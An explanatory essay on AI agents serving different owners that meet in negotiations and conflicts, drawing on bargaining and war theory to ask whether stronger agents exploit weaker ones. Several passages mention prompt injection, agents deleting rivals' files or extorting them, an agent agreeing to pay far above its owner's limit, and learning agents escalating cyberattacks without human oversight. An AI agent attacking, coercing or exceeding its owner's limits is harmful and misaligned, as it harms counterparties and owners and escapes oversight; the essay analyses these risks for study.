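# When AI agents with different owners meet: conflict, exploitation and whether the stronger agent wins

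## How agents with different owners meet, and what the claim about weaker agents says

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, sending messages or making transactions. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, does the planning. Ordinary software around it turns the plan into actions, such as opening a web page or placing an order, and returns the results to the model, which then plans the next step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it has this loop of planning, acting and observing. Agents now shop, negotiate and edit shared files for different people and companies, and sometimes the other party is an agent too. Whether the less capable agent then loses, and how badly, is disputed.

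An agent acts for an owner, or "principal" in economics, the person or organisation whose goals it has instructions to serve. Those instructions never cover everything. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to writing contracts, which can't cover every eventuality, and note that no shopper can rank every product an agent might come across. For example, "Find me a phone for about $500" leaves open whether $520 is acceptable, whether a refurbished phone counts, and how long to hold out for a discount. The agent has to fill these gaps itself, and it may do so badly.

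A company that runs ten agents of its own writes all their instructions, sets their permissions, can read all their logs and can shut them all down. When agents with different owners meet, no one has this control over both sides. Each side's monitoring stops at its own boundary, as Reid and colleagues point out, and neither side can inspect how the other's agent works or, on its own, take back a payment or file it has already sent. They have no common supervisor unless both owners have signed up to a marketplace's rules. Each side also has private information, such as the buyer's budget or how urgently the seller needs to clear stock, and good reason to keep it private. The agent on the other side, or its owner, is called the counterparty.

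A firm may build a customer-service agent for human customers. If a customer sends an agent instead, the firm's agent becomes part of a two-owner system, even though the firm never decided to run one.

### Where they meet

Consumer agents are the newest way for agents with different owners to meet. Dots, the assistants that OpenAI offers inside ChatGPT, can browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts their owner connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan on 2 December 2026; Meta and a startup called Instinct sell rival products. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as noticing a rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, or spotting that a television has dropped by $300 since the owner bought it and starting a refund request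 once the owner approves. In both examples, the agent deals with a company on its owner's behalf. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. American subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, so a person checks the payment but not necessarily the emails that led to it.

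Most people do not have one of these agents yet. Dots come with paid plans, and in July 2026 a little over 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users paid, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, or roughly one in eighteen.

Large companies had already begun using AI negotiators in procurement. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them to negotiate binding supplier contracts, at a volume no human team could manage, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). The AI may be negotiating with a person or another agent.

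Other encounters are unplanned. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms in mid-2026, found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, but that agents working for different people can meet in shared documents, calendars and code. Agents also meet on message platforms such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners. On that count, there were nearly ninety agents per owner, so many agents may represent very few interests.

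### Miscoordination, conflict, collusion and exploitation

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways meetings between agents with different owners fail by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to coordinate their actions. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which cars pull left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. The pair trained on different rules failed in 31 of 40, although both had the goal of letting the ambulance through.

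Conflict here means any case where agents with different but partly overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one without being worse for another. Economists call such an outcome off the Pareto frontier. Examples include wars, lawsuits and, in a milder hypothetical case, an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later. Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else, as when sellers' pricing agents settle on high prices and buyers pay them.

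Their definition of conflict covers both failed negotiations and cyberattacks. A narrower definition is more useful for asking who wins, in which agents with incompatible goals spend effort blocking or harming each other and both lose something by it. Exploitation, by contrast, means that one agent gains by using a weakness in another, such as credulity, a calculation error or haste to agree. Some weaknesses are specific to AI. In prompt injection, for example, an outsider plants text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows the outsider's instructions.

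Conflict and exploitation can each occur without the other. An agent that talks a gullible counterparty into overpaying by $50 moves $50 from one owner to another and destroys nothing, so Hammond and colleagues would not class the result as conflict. Two equally able agents can also wreck each other's work without either exploiting the other.

Greater ability might cure miscoordination, but it does not cure conflict in the same way. A bargainer who does not know the other side's limit has to weigh a better price against the risk of refusal, and sometimes both sides ask too much, so no deal is made. Hammond and colleagues trace conflict to incentives and conclude that general advances in AI may not fix it. It might help if agents could make binding commitments about their future conduct that the other side can see and believe, but this would also make their threats believable.

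### A price example

Suppose one agent is buying a used camera from another. The buyer's owner will pay at most $500, and the seller's owner will take no less than $400. These limits are their reservation prices. The $100 difference is the surplus, the total gain from the deal. At $450, each owner gains $50. At $490, the seller's owner gains $90 and the buyer's owner gains $10.

Now a second buyer offers the seller $470. This is the seller's outside option, which is what a party gets if it makes no deal with this counterparty. The seller will no longer accept less than $470, even though its agent is no cleverer than before. The surplus with the first buyer falls to $30, which is the most that buyer can now gain.

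A poor agent can lose its owner a share of the surplus or the whole deal, or it can accept a deal that is worse than none. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a simulated phone purchase in which the buyer hoped to spend $500 and the agent agreed to $900. If $500 was the buyer's true limit, the purchase left the buyer $400 worse off than no deal.

### Three strengths of one claim

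People who say that the weaker agent loses may mean that it gets worse terms on average, that it loses an open fight almost every time, or that people without the best agent will therefore grow steadily poorer until others own what was theirs. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

Jiaxin Pei, a researcher at Stanford, has made the claim about average terms outright: "Stronger agents can exploit weaker ones to get a better deal." The remark comes from a Stanford Digital Economy Lab newsletter article, reprinted by Stanford HAI, about consumer negotiations that Pei simulated with Zhu and other colleagues. Buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's, and weaker sellers lost up to 14% of their profit. These figures are closer than they look, because the first is a share of the price and the second a share of the gain. On a $450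 camera, 2% is $9, which is 18% of the buyer's $50 gain. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to its marketplace trial Project Deal, agents traded books on behalf of employees. When Anthropic re-ran the trading with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

The claim about open fights is harder to attribute to a named source. Hammond and colleagues come nearest. They warn that more powerful or more numerous agents might find it easier to persuade, out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones, leading to a world in which "might makes right". They also see large advantages for an agent that can issue credible threats or learn another's weaknesses over repeated meetings. This falls well short of "almost always", because they write "might", give no rate of winning, and discuss persuasion and bargaining at least as much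 as force.

More people expect, or at least worry about, dispossession. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues predict "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with high-frequency share trading. Agents could bargain far more often than people can, so a small advantage would be repeated many more times. Without regulation to counter this, they expect a risk of high economic inequality. Reid and colleagues describe a loop that would drive this inequality, in which a better agent wins better deals, the money buys computing power, and the computing power improves the agent further.

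The wider worry is agentic inequality, which Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) define in *Agentic Inequality* as disparities in power, opportunity and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents and from differences between the agents. They divide it into availability (whether someone has an agent at all), quality (what the agent can do) and quantity (how many agents someone can run). These can compound, as when a firm with thousands of good agents faces a customer with one mediocre agent. Even identical agents can serve people unequally, because some owners are better at using them. Access to frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, was already uneven in July 2026, when Axios reported that Anthropic was restricting its Mythos model to a small number of trusted organisations.

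Still, worse terms do not necessarily lead to dispossession. A household that overpaid by 2% on everything would lose about 2% of its spending every year, and that share would stay the same. It would grow only if the winner's gains were large compared with the price of more computing power, and if more computing power kept producing better deals. Reid and colleagues cite experimental evidence that more capable agents negotiate better, and describe the rest of the loop as an extrapolation.

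### What "stronger" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from what "weaker" means. Pei compared agents that ran on different models. Such comparisons usually use the capability gap, which is the difference in general ability between two agents' underlying models, as shown by size, generation or test scores. But general ability corresponds only loosely to skill at a particular task. Reid and colleagues describe today's capabilities as "jagged", meaning high in software engineering, where a program can check the result and errors surface quickly, and lower in law or long-range planning. They also note that developers train language models to be agreeable, which may not help in a negotiation. Sharp and colleagues similarly count disposition as part of an agent's quality, because an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly at a help desk.

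Speed is another advantage, separate from reasoning ability. In a race for the last concert ticket, the faster agent gets it even if it reasons poorly. An owner with many copies of an agent can approach a thousand sellers at once, or pose as a thousand independent customers. Money buys more computing power per decision and lets an owner wait for a better offer.

Access rights may matter most in a fight. A small model with the administrator's password to a server has an obvious advantage over a frontier model without it. Sharp and colleagues make a related point about commerce, where banks, cloud providers and software platforms decide which agents can reach which services. So we may learn little about other kinds of strength from a result about one kind, such as a bargaining experiment between a large model and a small one.

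### The case against

The economists reply first that agents can make possible some deals that would otherwise not happen. Suppose that haggling over the camera takes each owner an hour, and each values the hour at $60. The haggling costs $120 and the surplus is only $100, so there is no sale. If agents bring the cost close to zero, the sale goes ahead, and even a buyer whose poor agent gets only $10 of the surplus is $10 better off. Both sides can therefore gain, even if one gains far more. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to cut costs of this kind substantially by researching markets and checking prices. The argument is weaker for things the owner would have bought anyway, because there is no gain from a new deal to offset a bad bargain. Hadfield and Koh also caution that, although agents' mistakes leave prices undistorted if markets are large and the errors are independent and average out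 to zero, this would not hold if agents shared a bias towards certain marketplaces.

A modest agent may also be much better than none. Pei's 2% compares a weak agent with an equal one, but many people would otherwise face a company's agent alone. Sharp and colleagues think widely available consumer agents could keep firms in check by comparing prices and identifying deceptive practices. They also think "good enough" agents may spread as running costs fall and extra ability adds less and less. Recent prices are consistent with falling costs. Dots went from the $100 plan to the $20 plan in about two months, and Forlini reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Sharp and colleagues add that these agents may still remain worse than frontier models.

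The hardest objection to answer seems to be that position and rules matter more than skill. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier agent bargained with a purchaser agent. Within each set of runs, the researchers varied only the supplier's private knowledge, which at most included the purchaser's maximum budget. A high degree of private knowledge led to exploitation, and a moderate degree could make the market fail. An agent's instructions can also change its bargaining position. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's insight that a bargainer can gain by sending a delegate with different incentives, often one less desperate to agree. An owner can in theory choose an AI agent's temperament, whereas human delegates bring their own. A cheap model can also refuse to go above $450 as firmly as an expensive one.

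If both owners do this, the $100 of surplus may go to waste, as Hadfield and Koh themselves warn. Toughness can lose deals even when only one side tries it. PYMNTS describes a competition, run by researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One entrant had instructions that only winning mattered, and opposing agents routinely walked away from it.

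## Bargaining theory: what decides who gets the better deal

In the standard economic models, a bargainer's share depends on its alternatives, its patience, what it knows about the other side and whether it can make binding commitments. Economists deliberately left out skill. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed two highly rational people who were "equal in bargaining skill". Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of the models that followed, write that most economists before Nash had attributed the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability". They also leave the question of how to bargain better to psychology. The models therefore show how unequal a deal can be when both sides are equally able, but they can't show that skill is unimportant.

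### Outside options

Nash listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, rather than describing how the two sides haggle. No other deal should be better for both sides. If the two are in interchangeable positions, they should gain equally, which is how Nash expressed equal skill. Ruling out deals they would not have chosen anyway should not change their choice. Nash proved that only one agreement meets these conditions, the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. When they are dividing money, each side gets its outside option plus half of what remains after both outside options are subtracted.

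Suppose agents A and B have $100 to divide. Without a deal, A's owner would get $40 elsewhere and B's owner would get $10. The deal adds $50, so each side gains $25, and A gets $65 and B gets $35. The product of the gains is 25 × 25 = 625, while a 60–40 split would give 20 × 30 = 600.

The 65–35 split depends on what kind of alternative the $40 is. Binmore and colleagues report that when two sides haggle offer by offer, an alternative that one side could leave for affects the split only if it is better than what that side would get by staying. Two equally patient sides would split the $100 about evenly, because A's threat to leave for $40 is not credible when staying brings $50. If A could get $60 elsewhere, A would get $60 and B $40. The 65–35 split applies if the $40 and $10 are what the owners get when talks collapse by accident, or what they earn while talks drag on, as in a strike.

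The used camera, which the buyer values at $500 and the seller at $400, shows the difference. If a second buyer offers $470, the first buyer pays $485 under Nash's rule, halfway between $470 and $500, but only has to match the $470 in the haggling model. If the second offer is $430, the price rises to $465 under Nash's rule and stays at $450 in the haggling model. Binmore and colleagues warn that small changes to the procedure can change such results. For example, if a bargainer can end the negotiation as soon as the other side refuses its offer, the theory allows both outcomes in which a "final offer" is believable and outcomes in which it isn't.

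Other reasonable conditions can lead to a different split from Nash's. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) used a different set of four conditions and derived a different unique solution, in which each side's gain is proportional to the most it could get. Suppose that neither side has an outside option and a rule caps B's share of the $100 at $60. Nash's solution is still 50–50, because the cap removes only splits that it would not have picked anyway. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives A $62.50 and B $37.50. If A's owner favours their solution and B's owner favours Nash's, the two agents will ask for a total of $112.50, each with a principled reason for its demand.

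### Patience

Ariel Rubinstein modelled the process of haggling in 1982. One side proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes the next offer. Each side values money less the later it arrives. If a side's patience is 0.95, a dollar one round from now is worth 95 cents to it today. The first proposer's patience is written d1 and the other side's d2.

The first proposer must offer just enough that the other side would gain nothing by refusing. Let x be the share the first proposer keeps, and y the share the other side would keep if it refused and made the next offer. Then 1 − x = d2·y and, by the same reasoning, 1 − y = d1·x. Solving these equations gives x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

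If the first proposer's patience is 0.95 and the other side's is 0.90, the first proposer gets 0.10/0.145, or about 69%. If the values are swapped, it gets 0.05/0.145, or about 34%. Going first matters much less than patience, since the more patient side gets 69% when it opens and 66% when it does not. The advantage of going first disappears as the rounds get shorter, so it may matter little for agents that exchange offers within seconds.

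In this model, both sides work out what waiting would bring and agree in the first round, so the patient side never actually waits.

People's behaviour fits the prediction about patience. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices. An AI agent's owner can write patience into its instructions. Liang and Xu (2026) found in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that this setting accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their experimental design explained.

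In an even starker version of Rubinstein's model, each round costs each side a fixed sum. Suppose two sides are dividing $100, and a round costs one side $1 and the other $2. If the side with the lower cost makes the first offer, it gets the whole $100. If the side with the higher cost makes the first offer, it gets only $1. So if computing were the only cost of delay, a small, cheap model would beat an expensive frontier model. But the owner's urgency may well matter more than the cost of computing. Someone whose only phone has just broken needs a replacement quickly, whichever model negotiates for it.

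### Private information

In the models so far, each side knows the other's limits, and in the basic versions no deals fail. Real bargainers usually keep their limits private. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some worthwhile deals must then fail under any negotiation rules, even between perfect reasoners. Their result applies when one buyer and one seller trade voluntarily, get no outside subsidy and cannot tell in advance whether the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

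A buyer who would pay $500 gets a better price by acting as if its limit were $450, and a seller has the same reason to overstate the lowest price it would accept. Each exaggeration puts the deal at risk. A textbook chapter, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, shows that to make honesty worthwhile for both sides, a scheme has to give each of them the entire gain from trade, so the two rewards add up to twice what the trade creates.

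Suppose the buyer's and seller's limits are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible scheme completes a sale only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. It follows that seven out of sixteen worthwhile deals fail. These are the least valuable ones, so about 16% of the possible gains are lost.

One simple game does as well as any scheme can here. Each side names a price without seeing the other's, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. At the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, a seller with a limit of $40 asks for about $52, and a buyer with a limit of $60 bids about $48. They don't trade, although a sale at $50 would have left each of them $10 better off. Neither has made a mistake. For example, a seller who always asked for less would complete more sales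 but lose more on the price than the extra sales brought in. Some theorists explain damaging fights between rivals in a similar way.

Better reasoning can't remove this loss, because the theorem already assumes that both sides reason perfectly. Bergemann and colleagues mention the theorem as context for their finding that even the strongest AI negotiators left some gains unrealised. Software agents may be able to avoid the loss, however, because Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that neither side can check what the other reports about itself. Hammond and colleagues discuss agents that could prove facts about themselves, or reveal private information with a guarantee that this won't leave them worse off.

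According to the textbook chapter, the loss per person is also largest with one buyer and one seller, and it approaches zero as more buyers and sellers join. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however rich the trader is. They find that fully efficient trade is then possible even between two traders, if private information does not affect their preferences too strongly.

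### Commitment

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the advantage often goes to the party with fewer choices. He disliked the phrase "bargaining skill" because it suggests that the more intelligent party or the better debater has the advantage.

In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 won't work if the seller knows that the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if it pays above $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost the buyer $22,000, which is more than the buyer thinks it is worth. The seller can accept $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling also describes an agent who can serve the same purpose as the bet, because the agent's board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months.

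Suppose two AI agents have $100 to divide, and neither owner gets anything without a deal. One agent is a simple program that refuses any offer below $80. The other is far cleverer and can adopt any strategy. If the clever agent knows the program's rule, the best it can do is offer $80 and keep $20, since any lower offer leaves it with nothing. The clever agent gets the smaller share because it can foresee the refusal and adjust its offer.

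But the clever agent has to believe the refusal is real. Suppose it suspects a bluff and thinks a bluffer would accept $50. Offering $50 then gets it $50 if the other agent is bluffing and nothing if not, while offering $80 guarantees it $20. It should give in only if it is more than 60% sure the refusal is real.

Binmore and colleagues doubt that bargainers can often make commitments this convincing. An opponent can dismiss a "final offer" as bluster if the party making it would be better off backing down. Schelling himself notes that the seller of the house could track down the third party and pay for the buyer's release from the bet. AI agents have a similar difficulty because their owners can usually rewrite their instructions, which the counterparty usually can't read.

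Two agents with the $80 rule demand $160 between them and get nothing, so an agent earns less from the rule when more of the others have it too. Suppose flexible agents split evenly with each other and accept $20 from agents with the rule. An agent with the rule then does better than a flexible one as long as fewer than 60% of the agents it meets also have the rule. At exactly 60%, both kinds average $32 per encounter. If every agent were flexible, they would average $50. Letting agents back down does not necessarily prevent deadlock. Binmore and colleagues describe a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which both sides can back down but are penalized for it, and deadlock still occurs. Increasing the penalty need not make deadlock rarer.

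The clever agent can also commit itself. For example, it could announce that it will accept a demand for $80 only 60% of the time. The demand would then bring in $48 on average, so an opponent that can still choose would do better to ask for an even split. This doesn't help against a program that nobody will change. A 2025 forum post about hypothetical superintelligent agents, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, compares such programs to rocks with ultimatums. It argues that an intelligent agent can rarely convince others that it has become a rock before they make their own commitments. Its author later noticed a possible flaw in this argument. It may still be better to yield to a rock that became one without knowing that others would yield.

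Some owners can commit to a position more easily than others. Schelling points out that a party with many negotiations under way can convincingly say that a concession in one would weaken it in the rest. A shop with thousands of customers can say this if other customers would hear about the concession, but someone buying a single sofa can't. The shop would keep this advantage even if it replaced its agent with a weaker model.

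### What skill can add

Skill probably matters most when one side can work out what the other is hiding. Suppose a buyer values a camera at $500 and can make one final offer, and the lowest price the seller will accept is equally likely to be anything from $300 to $500. If the buyer's agent knows nothing more, its best offer is $400. Half of all sellers would accept, so the buyer gains $50 on average and the seller $25. If the buyer's agent can instead tell exactly what each seller's lowest price is, perhaps because the sellers' agents reveal it in conversation, it can offer just that amount. Every deal then goes through, the buyer's average gain doubles to $100, and the sellers gain nothing.

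This is good theoretical support for the claim that the weaker agent gets worse terms, although it relies on the buyer being able to make a final offer. There is also some evidence from people in the eBay study that Bergemann and colleagues cite, where experienced traders captured more of the surplus. But experience is only a rough stand-in for skill, and experienced traders may also have been more patient.

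Skill can also increase the total value of a deal. Nash illustrated his theory with two people, Bill and Jack, who own nine items between them and value them differently. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If these values are in dollars, the best trade gives Bill the pen, a toy and a knife, gives Jack a book, and creates $18 of value. Bill can pay Jack $9 so that both gain equally. If one side's agent was weak and considered only swapping the pen for the book, the trade would create $11. An equal split would then give each owner $5.50, which is $3.50 less than the best trade.

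Avoiding outright errors takes less ability than outwitting the other side. The simulated agent that agreed to pay far more for a phone than its owner had hoped only needed to refuse the price, and ordinary software can enforce a spending limit.

A good agent may also find a second buyer sooner, or bluff about having one, but it can't create one. If a camera's only possible buyer will pay at most $420 and its owner won't sell for less than $400, even the best negotiator can get the owner at most $20 more than that minimum.

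## Conflict theory: why agents would fight and how much strength counts

An agent that dislikes an offer can sometimes attack the other agent instead of walking away. If they share a server, for example, it might delete the other agent's files or lock it out. Most theory about such fights comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why wars happen even though fighting wastes resources. Both sides should prefer a settlement that gives each of them about what it could expect from a fight, without the waste.

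Suppose two agents want the same $100 worth of computing time. One is twice as strong, which gives it a 67% chance of winning a fight, and fighting costs each side $10. The stronger agent can expect $67 − $10 = $57 from a fight, and the weaker one $33 − $10 = $23. So both do better with any split that gives the stronger agent between $57 and $77. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its $20 width equals the total cost of fighting. He proved that such a range exists if there is one true probability of winning, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize as finely as they like.

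The weaker agent can do badly even without a fight. If the stronger agent can take what it wants and leave the other to accept this or fight back, it will take $77, because the weaker agent can expect only $23 from fighting. If fighting cost the weaker agent $30, the stronger one could take almost $97. If the weaker agent could take its share first, it would take $43 and leave $57, so moving first is worth $20 to either side. Counting only open fights would miss these losses. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion among the risks of advanced AI, such as a threat to hack another agent's system and cut its resources.

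### Why settlements fail

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the stronger agent puts its chances at 67% and the weaker agent puts its own at 60%, they want at least $57 and $50, which add up to more than the $100 available. They may disagree because each knows something the other doesn't, or because one copes better with a complex problem and so draws different conclusions from the same facts. Fearon counts the second cause as a limit on rationality and suspects that it may be the more important one. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances because an opponent refused to back down. Two agents that run on different models could easily draw different conclusions in this way.

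Even agents that agree on the odds of winning can end up fighting, because neither knows how much a fight would cost the other. Suppose the weaker agent's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, and only that agent knows the figure. The stronger agent could claim $67, and the weaker one would always accept. In Fearon's model, the stronger agent does better on average by claiming $72, even though the weaker one then fights one time in four. The higher claim gains the stronger agent only about $1 on average, and the weaker one loses about $4.

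The weaker agent has a reason to misstate how much a fight would hurt it, just as a buyer has a reason to understate the most it would pay, so asking it would not help. A signal of willingness to fight is convincing only if a less willing side would not want to send it. Mobilising troops can be a convincing signal, but it also makes war more likely.

Japan faced this difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan, which went on to win, had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew better how good its own reformed army was. But Russia had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. An agent that has found a flaw in its counterparty's software is in a similar position, because proving the threat shows the counterparty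 what to repair.

In other cases, both sides can see a settlement that beats fighting but can't trust each other to keep to it. One reason is that striking first gives an advantage. If the stronger agent wins 80% of the time when it attacks first and 55% when the weaker one does, it needs at least $70 to hold back and the weaker agent needs $35, which together exceed the $100 at stake. Fearon thinks the advantage is rarely this large between states and usually only narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept. It might be larger between software agents, where deleting one account can end the contest. The prospect of future dealings doesn't deter such an attack, since the victim may be unable to retaliate.

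A rapid change in strength can have the same effect. Imagine two equally strong agents that have to divide $100 in each of five rounds. Either can start a fight, which costs each side $10 and gives the winner all the money from then on. After the first round, an upgrade will raise one agent's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If its rival attacks at once, the rival can expect $240. If the rival waits, it can expect at most $170, with $100 from the first round and $70 from the other four, because the upgraded agent will offer it only what it could expect from fighting. So the rival attacks. Both agents would do better by splitting the money evenly in every round, but the upgraded agent can't credibly promise to keep doing so after the upgrade. Powell (2006) also traces breakdowns to large, rapid shifts in power. An owner can switch an agent to a better model overnight, so these shifts may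 be sudden.

Some prizes, such as a web address or an administrator's account, are hard to share. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars, because one side can pay the other or both can draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. A draw that gave the stronger agent a 67% chance would leave each side $10 better off than a fight with the same odds. Powell argues that acceptable settlements exist even when the prize cannot be divided. However, a draw only works if the loser accepts the result.

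### Conflict between advanced AI systems

Greater ability would not necessarily prevent these failures. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue that artificial general intelligences (hypothetical systems that could do most of what people can do) might fail to avoid conflict that is bad by their own standards. They add that some conflicts could harm people but not the systems. This second possibility applies to any agent with an owner. If neither agent in the $100 example counted its owner's $10 cost, settling would look no better to them than fighting.

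An AI agent may be able to prove how it will behave by letting another agent inspect its code, which a state can't do. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of an agent that commits to cooperate if and only if the other has made the same commitment. Hammond and colleagues describe many of the results on such commitments as still very much theoretical. An agent that receives a copy of its rival's code would have to verify that the rival really runs it. The code might also reveal weaknesses in the rival that the agent could attack. Inspection may matter less when two agents run on the same model, since each could reason that the other will probably make the same choice, and so hold back.

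The ability to make commitments can cause a fight, as when two agents each commit to demanding $80 of the same $100. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs lock in incompatible demands because each can check the other's commitment only after a delay.

The group proposes making failed talks less damaging without changing what anyone asks for. The agents could agree that, if talks fail, they will run a simulated war and accept its result. In the $100 example, this would save the $20, and the stronger agent would still win 67% of the time. Alternatively, an agent could give its successor an extra goal, so that threats target that goal instead of the things it really values. These arrangements spare a weaker agent the waste of a fight but don't improve its odds of winning. They can also fail if one side asks for more because failed talks would now do less damage, or if a hasty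 earlier commitment rules them out.

All of this assumes that agents consider what they could lose in a fight. But agents that learn by trial and error may learn only that aggression works. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, imagine two states whose agents attack and defend a computer network. The attacking agent learns that bolder attacks get it further into the network, and the defending agent learns that hitting back works better than passive defence. Without human oversight, the two could escalate until the attacks had serious effects outside the network.

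### How much an advantage is worth

The 67% in the example rests on an assumption about how strength turns into victory. Economists describe this with a contest function. In a common version, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, takes from the economist Gordon Tullock, a side with strength s1 beats a side with strength s2 with probability

p = s1^m / (s1^m + s2^m)

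The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage is. The result can represent either the chance of winning the whole prize or a share of it.

| Stronger side's advantage | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% stronger | 51% | 52% | 62% |
| Twice as strong | 59% | 67% | 97% |
| Ten times as strong | 76% | 91% | over 99.9% |

So whether the weaker agent almost always loses a fight depends on m as well as on the gap in strength. To win 95% of fights, an agent has to be 19 times as strong as its opponent if m is 1, but only 1.8 times as strong if m is 5.

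The value of m depends on the kind of contest. In a pure race, such as a race for the last concert ticket, m is effectively infinite. Hirshleifer notes that Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat also make victory certain for the larger force, after adjusting for fighting quality. Where luck plays a large part, m is low. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, discusses the difficulties of estimating such functions from data. For AI agents, strength is also hard to measure, and test scores capture it only loosely.

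Hirshleifer also proposes a function that depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. He thinks it suits fights in which the loser has somewhere to hide, information is poor or the winner gets tired. Under this function, a side that makes no effort still keeps something. In one example, the two sides fight equally well, but the prize is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. The side that values it more puts in effort worth 66. The other makes no effort and keeps 7% of the prize, because resisting would take effort worth more than what it could win back.

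### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer or smaller contenders often gain ground on richer ones by fighting harder. In his model, which Heley (2022) sets out step by step, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. What they produce goes into a common pool, and the fighting determines each side's share.

In a simple version, one side has $200, the other has $100, and m is 1. An extra dollar of fighting costs both sides the same and brings both the same advantage, so each spends $75 on fighting. That is 75% of the poorer side's money and 37.5% of the richer side's. The remaining $150 goes into the pool and is split equally, so both sides end up with $75, which is less than either had at the start.

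The result changes when fights are more decisive. If m is 5, the poorer side puts its whole $100 into fighting and the richer side spends about $119. The richer side started with twice as much as the poorer one and ends up with about 2.4 times as much, $57 to $24. Hirshleifer similarly finds that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough.

His paradox is also about wealth, whereas the claim about AI agents is mostly about ability. Suppose each side has $150, m is still 1, and one side has a better agent that makes each dollar it spends on fighting four times as effective. The side with the worse agent then spends $100 on fighting and the other spends $50, but the side with the worse agent gets only $50 of the pool while the other gets $100. The extra spending narrows a 4 to 1 advantage to 2 to 1 but doesn't remove it.

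A weaker side may also fight a battle it expects to lose. Fearon suggests that small groups such as the Chechens have fought much larger powers to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. Fighting for reputation could also make sense for an AI agent that will meet many other strong counterparties, if they hear about the fight.

### Attack and defence

An agent can be good at breaking into systems and poor at protecting them, and the two tasks may not be equally hard. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model ground invasions and cyberattacks and find that when attacker and defender both invest more, this helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

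In the cyberattack model, each side finds flaws in a program at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can use 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 of them on average. If each finds five, the average is 2.5. It falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds all ten. When investment is low, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but a defender that invests enough misses few.

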